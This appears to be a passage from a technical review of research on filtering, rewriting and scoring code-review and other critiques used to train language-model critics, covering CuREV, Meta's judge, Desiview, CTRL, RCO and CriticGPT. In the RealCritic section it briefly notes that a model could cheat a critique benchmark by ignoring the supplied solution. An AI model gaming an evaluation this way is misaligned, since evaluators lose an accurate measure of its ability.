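A year later, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) presented a gentler version, CuREV+. It keeps a comment unchanged if it is civil and scores at least 7 for both clarity and conciseness, and 92,894 comments met this standard. The model rewrote the other 77,824, using ten randomly chosen good comments as style examples for each.

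A comment can be clear and concise without being specific or actionable. CuREV+ keeps "Why was this change made?" as a high-quality comment because it is short and clear, although it would probably count as noise under Liu's definition. The rewriting did make the comments more actionable, though, raising the share that prescribed an action from 62.6% to 90.2% in CuREV and 92.2% in CuREV+.

The reported gains in clarity and conciseness need correcting. According to both papers, average clarity rose from 6.89 to 8.96 in CuREV and average conciseness from 7.71 to 8.05. The two starting figures must have been swapped, because civil comments, which make up almost 99% of the original data, averaged 7.75 for clarity and 6.93 for conciseness. With the figures switched back, clarity rose by about 1.3 points instead of 2.1, and conciseness by about 1.2 instead of 0.3. The same model rewrote and graded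 the comments, which is another reason not to rely on these scores.

The more important tests examined what other models could do with the comments. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran two experiments with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model for programming, using all three versions of 20,000 comments.

| Measure | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of generated comments | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
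| Revisions identical to the human's, out of 20,000 | 408 | 445 | 463 |
| Similarity of revisions to the human's (CodeBLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

In the first experiment, they trained a separate copy of the model on three quarters of the comments in each version and tested it on the rest of that version. The model trained on CuREV+ therefore had to predict CuREV+ comments rather than the originals. The rise in BLEU looks far larger than anything Liu and colleagues found, but it may only mean that the cleaned comments are easier to predict.

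There are good reasons to think they are. Suppose the reference comment is "Consider adding a test for empty lists" and the model writes "Consider adding a null check". The advice is different, but the first three words match, which raises the BLEU score. Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that such repetition may have inflated CuREV's score. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because far fewer CuREV+ comments begin with "consider" and the score was almost as high. The rewriter's access to the diff may matter more. If the rewriter replaced a reviewer's outside knowledge with something visible in the diff, the new comment would be easier to predict from the diff alone.

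That could be a real benefit, since a model trained on comments that nobody could infer from the diff learns to guess. Checking this would require testing all three copies on the same unaltered human comments, as Liu and colleagues did, or asking people to judge the output.

The second experiment is fairer because the correct answer was the same for both versions of a comment. The model received a code change and one version of the comment on it, and had to revise the code. The correct answer was the human programmer's own revision. The model reproduced that revision exactly in 2.0% of cases with the original comments and 2.3% with CuREV+, a difference of 55 cases. Chance could easily produce a difference of 30 between counts of this size, so the gain is probably real, but it is small. Exact match is a strict test, because many good revisions differ from the human's in some detail. CodeBLEU,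 which also compares the structure of the code, rose by more.

This experiment didn't retrain the reviser, so it shows that the rewritten comments were easier to follow but doesn't measure any gain from training on them. It is also uncertain whether the wording made the difference. The rewriter was about ten times the size of the reviser and had the code, so it may have identified the necessary change itself and put it in the comment. A useful control would be to have the large model comment on the same code without seeing a human comment. If the reviser did as well with those comments, the human critiques would be contributing nothing.

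Neither experiment measures the effect of dropping comments. Each original comment in the sample had a rewritten counterpart, so the sample included none of the 5,895 dropped comments, and the differences come entirely from rewriting.

### What rewriting loses

Of CuREV's 170,718 comments, 126,340 (74%) begin with "consider", and more than 17,000 begin with "consider adding a". In CuREV+, about 6% begin with "consider", and many others open with phrases such as "can we", "should we" and "please". A measure of similarity among the comments fell from 0.25 in CuREV to 0.14 in CuREV+. Ben Sghaier and colleagues don't report the same figures for the original comments, so it's unclear how much variety CuREV+ still loses.

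The loss matters because the code's author judges how serious the reviewer is partly by how a comment is phrased. One reviewer wrote that the author needed to use a different function because the current one didn't do the job. CuREV's version begins "Consider using", which makes a necessary repair sound optional. A critic model trained on such comments would have trouble learning to distinguish crashes from matters of taste.

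Rewriting can also change what the reviewer meant. Another reviewer asked, after some swearing, whether an invalid ID should be −1 or 0. The CuREV version recommends returning 0 for consistency with error-handling conventions. The CuREV+ version asks for neither number and recommends returning a more explicit value or raising an exception. These recommendations conflict, and the reviewer made neither of them. A model trained on these comments therefore learns Llama's recommendations as if they were human feedback.

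Ben Sghaier and colleagues checked whether meaning survived using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context. The average was 0.90 for the comments rewritten for CuREV+ and 0.84 for those in CuREV. That suggests the gentler method stays closer to the originals, though the first average covers only the 77,824 poor comments and the second covers all the comments. But a question and an instruction about the same variable share many words, so a high score doesn't rule out a change from one to the other.

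A rewriter that follows its instructions has the opposite weakness. It should preserve the message of the mistaken comment about the averaging function and improve the prose, which would make the comment more persuasive without correcting it.

Selective rewriting avoids some of these problems by leaving good comments alone, but someone has to decide which ones are good. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted how many comments would pass at different cut-offs. Their table lists the chosen cut-off as 6, and 54% of comments exceed it. At a cut-off of 7, only 28% pass, while at 5, 95% do. A one-point change can therefore determine whether the model rewrites almost nothing or most of the dataset. The results are much less sensitive to the relevance cut-off, where moving from 2 to 6 raises the share of dropped comments only from 0.9% to 4.0%.

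They describe their cut-off as a balance point, but they didn't train models at other cut-offs to see which worked best. A different grader might also choose different comments. When they had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, score 1,668 of the comments, its conciseness scores correlated with Llama's at only 0.34.

### Grading feedback at Meta

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that more than 5,000 engineers at Meta have used. One model, the collector, looks for problems in a code change. Another, the judge, scores each reported problem, and the system shows engineers only those that pass. Wong and colleagues trained both models from Llama-3.1-70B using filtered human critiques.

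For the collector, Wong and colleagues took human review comments on about 6,000 code changes and had an unmodified Llama model mark each comment good or bad. The model's instructions come closer to specificity and actionability than anything in CuREV. A comment was bad if it referred to something outside the change, picked at trivial points, gave the author nothing to act on or failed to identify a specific problem. The model rewrote the good comments as short explanations, and Wong and colleagues dropped the bad ones, leaving about 5,000 code changes with comments to imitate.

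Training on the filtered comments gave no improvement. Precision, the share of reported problems that were also in a reference list, was 11.3% before training and 11.1% after. Recall went from 8.1% to 7.6%. Wong and colleagues built the reference list from problems that other companies' models had found and engineers had confirmed. It covers only about 80 code changes, so small differences mean little. Even so, the result fits poorly with the claim that models trained on cleaned comments do better. Liu and colleagues saw gains with much weaker models, and a capable model may have less to learn from imitating ordinary review comments, even well-filtered ones. Unfiltered comments might also have made the collector worse, but Wong and colleagues didn't test that.

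The judge learned from a different kind of critique. Engineers who tried out the collector gave each reported problem a thumbs up or down and could add a written explanation. Wong and colleagues chose this format because engineers were more willing to criticise one review than to compare two. The feedback covered about 1,500 code changes, but much of it was poor.

Wong and colleagues therefore had a Llama model grade each piece of feedback from 0 to 5. They told the model that good feedback should point out the specific problem in the review, and to reserve 0 for feedback it couldn't understand. The model also rewrote the feedback as a one-sentence critique, using its own knowledge of software engineering. Where the feedback was poor or missing, it had to make up a critique that matched the thumbs up or down. The researchers then removed the low-graded feedback and trained the judge on the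 rest.

On 200 reviews, half with a thumbs up and half with a thumbs down, the trained judge agreed with the engineers 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model and 50% for guessing. The gain over the untrained model is 12 more correct answers. Much of what the judge learned may have been strictness. In a sample of 1,000 reported problems, the two models disagreed about whether 38 were valid, and the trained judge rejected 35 of those. Wong and colleagues looked through these cases and thought the trained judge's verdicts were closer to the engineers' views. But a model might have learned to be stricter from the thumbs without any written critiques.

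The judge was still useful for further training. Wong and colleagues used it to score the collector's own reports, formed 8,400 pairs of better and worse reports, and trained the collector to prefer the better ones. Training from the original model raised precision to 14.6%, with recall at 7.8%. Training from the version already trained on cleaned comments gave 13.5% precision and 9.3% recall. The cleaned comments may therefore have helped a little as preparation, even though they had no effect by themselves.

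Meta's pipeline drops some critiques, rewrites others and invents a few. Wong and colleagues did not train a judge on the raw feedback, so nobody can tell which step produced the gain. Separating the effects would require running the same test on models trained on four sets of equal size: raw critiques, critiques that pass the filter, rewritten critiques, and critiques that the rewriting model produced without human feedback. Liu and colleagues compared the first two and found a modest advantage for the filtered critiques.

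## The case for judging a critique by the revision it produces

Specific, actionable comments are valuable because they help people improve their work. On this view, the two qualities are only proxies for improvement, which developers could measure directly by revising the work with a critique and checking whether it got better. A filter based on that result would ignore the critique's wording. It would keep the question "Can this list ever be empty?" if the question led someone to handle empty lists, and drop the mistaken comment about counting from zero if the revised function failed a test.

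### How much a critique adds

Suppose a reviser, who may be a person or a model, receives a task x, a first draft y₀ and a critique c, and writes a revision y₁. If Q(y₁) is the quality of that revision, the value of the critique is

V(c) = E[Q(y₁) | x, y₀, c] − E[Q(y₁) | x, y₀]

E is the average over many attempts, since a model rarely revises a draft the same way twice. The first term is the average quality of revisions made with the critique, and the second is their average quality when the same reviser works on the same draft without it.

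For code, quality can be 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, so each average is a pass rate. In this made-up example, a model revises the averaging function 20 times with each critique. The tests are two ordinary lists and an empty one, for which the function should return None.

| Critique | Passing revisions out of 20 | Pass rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 30% | |
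| "This could be more robust." | 8 | 40% | +10 points |
| "The last line divides by zero when the list is empty. Return None in that case." | 18 | 90% | +60 points |
| "Python counts from zero, so len(scores) is one too high. Divide by len(scores) - 1." | 1 | 5% | −25 points |
| The corrected function, with no explanation | 20 | 100% | +70 points |

The original function fails the empty-list test, so anyone who compared the revisions with the draft would credit the vague comment with a gain of 40 points. The model would have gained 30 of those without any comment. Even the remaining 10 may be due to chance, because with 20 attempts with the comment and 20 without it, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take around 180 attempts of each kind.

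### Training on revisions that worked

An early version of the idea kept the revisions and discarded the critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that 100 pieces of human feedback were enough to bring OpenAI's GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising texts. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 pieces of feedback in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) and named the method imitation learning from language feedback.

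In this method, a person reads a model's summary of a Reddit post and describes the summary's most important shortcoming. A model then uses that feedback to write five revisions, and a model picks the one that best incorporates it. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce the chosen revision directly from the post.

Human raters preferred the chosen revisions to the first drafts 69.1% of the time. A randomly picked revision won 63.9% of the time, and a revision written without any feedback won 59.4%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about half of the gain came from asking the model to try again. The feedback added 4.5 points, and choosing among the revisions added another 5.2.

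The selection step measured adoption, because the model judged whether a revision followed the feedback, not whether the summary was better. The model was also a weak judge. Its picks beat random ones 56% of the time, while picking the longest revision would have done so 65% of the time.

A model trained on the chosen revisions wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. For a model trained on the human-written summaries, the figure was 28.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. With only 100 pieces of feedback, the method did worse than the model that had written the first drafts, which had not happened in the 2022 experiment. Scheurer and colleagues suspect the feedback was responsible. In 2022, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often stated what the new summary should include, whereas the crowd workers' feedback was more varied.

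With code, tests can replace the weak judge. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain what was wrong with programs that had failed their tests. A model used these explanations to revise the programs, and only revisions that passed every test went into the training data. The share of new problems that the trained model solved at the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of 38%.

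They also checked that the content of the feedback mattered. Before any training, the model repaired 2.0% of the failed programs at the first attempt with the right feedback, and 0.4% with unrelated feedback. Within ten attempts, it repaired 13.8% and 4.0%, respectively. However, the researchers had already read the feedback and removed any that was incorrect, so the experiment doesn't show how well tests alone would work with unreliable critics. The annotations were also expensive. Each piece of feedback with a corrected program took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

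### Using the author's own fix

An archive of code reviews usually contains no tests, but it often contains the code that the author wrote after reading a reviewer's comment. In *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used that code to score comments with a method called Desiview. They call a comment "desired" if it identifies a problem that the author then fixes.

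Desiview measures how much easier it is to predict the fix after reading the comment. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

score = PPL(fix | code) − PPL(fix | code, comment)

N is the number of tokens in the fix. If a model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. If the comment raised those probabilities to one half, the perplexity would drop to 2 and the comment would score 2. Desiview takes the median score from four language models and keeps a comment if the median is above zero. No model has to write a revision, so the method takes much less computation than revising the code.

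Two graduate students labelled 600 comments from the CodeReviewer dataset as desired or not by checking whether the later code change was related to the comment. Desiview identified the desired comments with 89% precision and 80% recall. GPT-4o, which read the comment and both versions of the code, had 80% precision and 64% recall. A simple change-trigger rule found every desired comment, but its precision was only 52%, so in nearly half of the cases it accepted, the code had changed for some other reason.

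Desiview kept 43% of the 150,406 training comments. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the kept comments and compared them with the same models trained on all 150,406. For 300 code changes, people checked the generated comments against the original reviewers' comments. With filtering, Llama 3.1's comments pointed to the same place 236 times, up from 206, and described the same problem or solution 48 times, up from 38. For Llama 3, matches on the problem or solution rose only from 50 to 55. All 300 original comments had also passed the Desiview filter, which gave the models trained on filtered comments an advantage.

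Desiview measures adoption better than the change trigger does, but it doesn't measure whether the change improved the code. Like the change trigger, it would reward the mistaken comment about counting from zero if the author acted on it.

In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) present CoRAL, a system that trains models to write review comments and uses a model as the reviser. They first trained CodeLlama-7B, a small open model for code, to imitate human comments, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. One reward measured how similar in meaning the generated comment was to the human one. For the other two, a second copy of CodeLlama revised the code using the generated comment, and the reward depended on how well its output matched the human programmer's revision.

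The median BLEU score against the human reviewers' comments was 7.05 after imitation alone, 7.68 with the reward for similar meaning, and 8.67 with a reward based on the similarity between the two revisions. The last result is surprising because that reward did not involve comparing the comment with the human one. Comments that allow another model to make the right change apparently tend to resemble what the reviewer wrote.

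The other revision-based reward, which used the second model's prediction loss, reached only 7.31, so the choice of measure matters as much as the decision to look at revisions. Both versions also treat the human's fix as the only right answer, so a comment that led to a different but equally good fix would receive a lower reward.

### Rewarding critics for corrections

Tests avoid that problem because any program that passes them counts as correct. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses tests to train a critic model with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a programming problem and an attempted solution, then writes several critiques. A separate reviser writes a new program for each critique, and the critique scores 1 if that program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then raises the probability of the critiques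 that scored above the group's average.

A developer ranking critiques of the same draft doesn't have to measure the pass rate without a critique, because it is the same for all of them. Archives of human critiques rarely allow such a ranking, since most drafts have only one critique or a few on different points. To decide whether to keep a single critique, the developer does need to know how the reviser would have done without it.

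A critique can also do harm, by persuading the reviser to change a program that was already right. The pass rate after revision is

P(right after) = P(right before) × P(stays right) + P(wrong before) × P(becomes right)

On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the reviser solved 7.88% before receiving any critique. These were the results after one round of critique and revision, all as percentages of the whole set:

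| Critic | Wrong programs put right | Right programs broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviser's own model, untrained as a critic | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| The same model after imitation training | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| The same model after CTRL | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The imitation-trained critic learned from critiques that a model wrote with access to the test results, which should have made them unusually accurate. It helped the reviser repair more programs than the untrained critic did, but it also led the reviser to break more than a third of the correct programs. With the CTRL critic, the reviser repaired about as many programs as it did with GPT-4o as the critic, and broke fewer than half as many. Much of the CTRL critic's advantage therefore came from not prompting changes to correct code. Critiques that recommend no change teach a critic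 to do this, and a strict filter for actionability would discard them.

*RefCritic* (2025), which trained critics on mathematics problems, also found that imitation was not enough. It rewarded critics both for correctly judging whether a solution was right and for helping another model improve it.

Whether a critique correctly judges a solution as right or wrong is easier to score than the revision it produces, and some earlier benchmarks counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check critiques from one such benchmark. These reviewers rated 30.1% of the critiques as poor. Most of the poor critiques had still passed, because 26.0% of all the critiques were poor but reached the right verdict.

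*RealCritic* instead asks a model to critique a solution and then correct it, and scores the corrected answer. The benchmark has 2,093 questions in mathematics and science, with right and wrong solutions in about equal numbers. GPT-4o's corrected answers were right 55.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for the supplied solutions and 58.6% when it solved the questions directly. Only two of the six models tested did better by correcting someone else's solution than by working alone. The supplied solutions are an easy baseline to beat, as the broken draft is for revisions of the averaging function.

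A model could also cheat by ignoring the supplied solution and solving the problem from scratch, in which case a good final answer would not be evidence of the critique's quality. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to limit this.

### Critiques that give away the answer

In the averaging example, the corrected function received the highest score although it explained nothing. Any measure based on revisions has this weakness, because when a critic supplies the whole answer, the reviser only has to copy it.

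Some training methods deliberately give the model the correct answer. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic receives the correct answer to a mathematics problem and is instructed never to reveal it, but the template that passes the critic's feedback to the model adds the answer at the end.

Whether it matters that a critique gives away the solution depends on the critique's purpose. If a human reviewer worked out the correct code from the diff, a critic model that learns to do the same has learned something useful. The CTRL critic can't see the tests while it writes, so it must find a solution before it can give one away. But a critique that contains the answer may be a poor way to teach the model that made the mistake. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, a worked solution improved the model less than step-by-step criticism of its own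 attempt, even though copying the solution would have produced a perfect revision.

One remedy is to test whether the critique helps the reviser with a related problem. A reviser who read the comment about dividing by zero might also handle empty lists in a function that finds the median, while one who had only pasted in the corrected average might not. This test would more closely match what developers want from training, but every critique would need a suitable second problem.

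### The cost of many revisions

The largest of these experiments to go beyond tasks with tests is refinement-oriented critique optimization, or RCO, by Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*. It covers conversation, summaries and general questions as well as mathematics and code. A judge model compares each revision with the first draft, and the critique's score is

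CU(c) ≈ (1/M) Σ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

M is the number of revisions. PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision yⱼ, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it prefers the draft.

For each draft, a critic wrote four critiques, and the original model revised its draft five times with each critique. The judge then compared every revision with the draft twice, once in each order, to cancel out any preference for the first or second text. Training one critic on 8,000 drafts therefore took 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgements.

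Training raised the score of Llama-3-8B's critiques from 75.8 to 84.3 out of 100, with GPT-4 as the judge in the final test. CU has no term for revision without a critique, but Yu, Xiang and colleagues measured that separately, and it scored 72.6. So the untrained critic added about 3 points and the trained one about 12. Three of the five untrained critics scored below 72.6, so on average the reviser would have done better without those three.

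Fewer revisions might be enough, since the results were only slightly worse with two critiques per draft and one revision per critique. But using fewer revisions works for training because errors in individual scores partly cancel out over thousands of examples, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to keep one particular critique.

Liu and colleagues filtered 117,739 comments for about $50. Scoring the same comments with five revisions that use each comment and five that don't would require a model to write almost 1.2 million revisions. Developers could reduce that number by applying a criteria filter first, or by revising only where the criteria give an unclear result. But they would then never test the comments that the criteria rejected, including the questions and blunt remarks that an outcome filter is supposed to keep.

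### How the score depends on the reviser

A critique that helps one reviser may be useless to another. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reviser matters on 1,000 writing tasks. They replaced an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reviser with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the critiques the same, and the improvement from revision grew by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. It grew by only 0.09 points when they kept the smaller reviser and enlarged the critic by the same amount.

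One of their examples concerns a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. The smaller critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a rival, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A judge that saw only the critiques preferred the larger critic's, by 9.00 to 8.33. But the reviser carried out only isolated pieces of that plan and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's suggestions.

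An outcome filter with a weak reviser would therefore tend to keep requests for easy changes and lose some of the most valuable criticism. A very strong reviser creates the opposite problem, because it may not need the comment. Any leading model today would probably handle the empty list in the averaging function correctly without help, so its pass rate would be close to 100% with or without the correct comment. The formula would then give the comment a value near zero, although it would be an excellent example for a critic model to imitate.

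It makes sense to use a reviser similar to the model that will learn from the critiques. Kim and colleagues tested this by training three critics, each with a different reviser, and using all three to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself raised the model's writing score by 3.63 points on a 100-point scale. The critic trained with a smaller Qwen model raised it by 2.75 points, and the one trained with a small Llama model raised it by 2.29. Outcome scores therefore carry over to other revisers to a considerable extent, but developers may need to recalculate them as their models improve.

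Revisers may also follow bad advice. When tests reveal the damage, the measure is working as intended, and the mistaken comment on the averaging function gets its −25 points. Bad advice is harder to detect when the reviser ignores it and repairs the real fault, because the critique then appears to have helped. Kim and colleagues gave their reviser critiques written for entirely different texts, and the revisions still scored 0.55 points higher than the drafts. Revising without any critique gained 0.97 points, and only this comparison shows that the mismatched critiques did harm.

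*ReCrit* (2026) approaches the problem by training the reviser. A model answers a science question, receives supportive, neutral or opposing feedback at random, and answers again. Its reward depends on both answers, so giving up a correct answer under criticism counts differently from failing a question that was too hard. A reviser trained to resist bad advice could make outcome scores more reliable, as long as it didn't also learn to resist good advice.

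### Results against ratings of the text

Kim and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between outcome scores and ratings of specificity and actionability. They trained copies of one critic with different rewards. For the outcome reward, a judge model compared the revision with the draft, without access to the critique. For the quality reward, the same model rated the critique without access to any revision, and the reward averaged six ratings, including specificity, actionability, importance and faithfulness to the text. A third reward, TAISCORE, used the draft, critique and revision together. The judge assessed whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

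The table shows how much Qwen3-8B improved its texts by revising them once on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that an evaluator model scores out of 100. The last column shows the improvement minus what the model gained by revising without a critique.

| Source of the critique | Gain over the draft | Gain over unaided revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 | 0.04 |
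| A much larger critic, with no special training | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critic trained on quality ratings | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critic trained on outcomes | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | 2.78 | 1.81 |

The outcome reward beat the quality-rating reward by only 0.21 points. The results were also close when Kim and colleagues used the revisions to train the model that wrote the drafts. The outcome reward led by 75.63 to 75.18 on WritingBench, but the quality-rating reward led by 49.75 to 45.14 on a set of tasks testing creative and stylistic writing. Repeated runs on those tasks varied by several points, so neither reward has a dependable lead.

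The outcome reward may have been at a disadvantage because it had only three values (better, equal and worse). The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and if all four led to a better text, they earned the same reward and provided no training signal. The quality ratings could still distinguish between them. Even so, the result counts against the view that features of a critique's text are an inferior substitute for its outcome. TAISCORE did best by combining the outcome reward with the quality ratings, and it could also detect when a text had improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

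Without tests, all these scores depend on a model's opinion of what makes writing better. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company rescore 800 of the revisions. The two models agreed on which of two critiques was better 78% of the time, excluding cases where either model scored a tie. They could still share a bias, such as favoring longer texts. In a small blind test, however, people preferred the TAISCORE-trained writer to one trained with the larger critic's help, by 35 texts to 7.

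RCO gives stronger support for judging critiques by the revisions they produce, though it tests this against a different alternative. Yu, Xiang and colleagues trained one set of critics on revision results and another on a judge's preferences between critiques. With Llama-3-8B, training on revision results raised the score from 75.8 to 84.3, while training on preferences lowered it to 72.9. Human evaluators found the preference-trained model's critiques nearly as well written as RCO's, and far better written than those of an untrained model almost nine times its size. But when compared with revisions based on RCO's critiques, the revisions based on its critiques did no better than those based on the larger model's.

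The preferred critiques tended to be thorough in their analysis but vague about what to change, whereas RCO's critiques contained concrete suggestions that the reviser could easily follow. Rewarding results thus produced something much like actionability, although no one had asked for it. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, calls its outcome score an "actionability reward". Feedback earns this reward by helping a fixed model correct its answer, however the feedback is worded.

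All of these comparisons use critiques written by models. For human critiques, the closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who filtered comments by wording, and Desiview, which filtered comments from the same source by the code author's later fix. Both filters improved results, but the experiments used different models, baselines and test sets, so they can't show which filter selects better training data.

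## The case for checking correctness and expertise first

The mistaken comment about counting from zero can pass both the criteria and any filter based on adoption, and few archives include a test that would catch it. Wrong critiques like this one will reach the training data unless someone competent checks them first.

The danger is greatest in imitation training. Learning to write "This could be more robust" makes a model less helpful, but learning the comment about counting from zero teaches it a false rule about Python, which it may then apply to any function that calls `len`.

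### How specific critiques go wrong

A specific critique makes more claims that can be false than a vague one such as "This could be more robust," which makes hardly any. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Of these points, 422 were criticisms with supporting reasons, which a model broke down into their stated and unstated premises. The students checked 1,748 premises, about four per criticism. If each of four premises had an independent 95% chance of being true, all four would be true 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

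Overall, 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers alleged were false or rested on a false premise. *CoCoReviewBench* gives some idea of where such errors occur. Authors most often disputed reviewers' points about concrete technical details, such as experimental set-up or the choice of comparisons. Reviewers also write a lot about these subjects, so the number of disputes doesn't give an error rate. However, a criteria filter would keep many of the disputed points.

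The filter might even raise the share of errors. Reviewers who are unsure tend to ask a question or add "I think", and those comments are the first to go when a filter looks for clear requests. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong comments after filtering is

P(wrong | kept) = P(wrong) × P(kept | wrong) / P(kept)

A filter raises the share of wrong comments if it keeps a larger fraction of the wrong comments than of the right ones. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are flat instructions, 12 of them wrong, and the other 40 are questions or hedged remarks, 4 of them wrong. Keeping only the instructions raises the share of wrong comments from 16% to 20%.

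The closest available evidence points the other way. Ryu and colleagues found that 26.4% of reviewers' questions were misinformed, compared with 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed. Dropping every question would have lowered the misinformed share slightly, from about 18% to 15%. But they counted a question as misinformed if the paper already answered it. Such a question wastes the author's time without asserting anything false, so the two rates measure different problems. A direct test would sort claims by how firmly reviewers stated them and compare their error rates.

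Regardless of error rates, a filter that removes every sign of doubt also leaves a critic model with no examples of a reviewer being unsure. The model will then probably state its guesses as firmly as its best findings.

### Finding more problems and inventing more

Measuring how often critiques are wrong is hard when a critic and an author may simply disagree. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem by planting errors. They paid people to write summaries of one aspect of a text, some of them deliberately misleading, and to record the flaw hidden in each misleading one. Other workers then wrote as many critiques as they could. Some worked alone, while others could also choose from eight critiques by a language model. The writers of the misleading summaries judged the critiques.

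| | Working alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

More than a quarter of the critiques that people wrote alone were judged invalid, although the judges may have been too harsh on critiques of their own summaries. When the model helped, the share of invalid critiques barely changed, but the number of invalid critiques rose by about 70%.

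McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI used the ratings to train a critic model called CriticGPT. The model attached its comments to quoted passages of code, so the location of each problem was very specific.

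CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did.

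In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program. It quoted the line that imports a library and recommended a different name for the library, then quoted the encryption step and warned that skipping a check could lead to security breaches. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critique's comments describes a bug that doesn't exist, but they don't say which. A reader couldn't tell from the wording and would have to know the library.

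Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which contain more real problems but also more invented ones. CriticGPT's developers didn't know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, produced critiques with fewer invented bugs than the model's own and caught a similar number of real ones.

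The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for establishing the facts first. Raters comparing two critiques of ordinary flawed code often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed much more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed far worse on automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings caused this.

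### Better critics and separate checks

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, treat a comment as worth showing when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, S the saving from a real bug caught, V the cost of checking the comment and F the further damage from a false alarm, the condition is

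p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F)

For example, if catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15, a comment is worth showing when it is more than 27% likely to be right (20/75). If a false alarm wastes another hour instead, the threshold rises to 54% (65/120).

Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automatic checks that score a model's code during training, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. That reasoning doesn't apply to critiques that a model will imitate, for which F should be high.

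The balance between real and invented problems also depends on what the critic can see and do. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) still found that AI reviewers told to find every hidden problem reported many spurious ones. But *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a larger test later that year using 174 code changes known to have introduced bugs, showed that the trade-off isn't fixed. When the models criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them, all four found more of the known bugs and made a larger share of useful comments.

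Their results also show a limit of checking correctness. Judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A reviewer of the averaging function could correctly recommend a shorter loop and a line of documentation, and still miss the crash on an empty list. Both comments would pass a check that they were specific, actionable and true. To train a critic that finds serious faults, developers also need to know which faults a critique missed.

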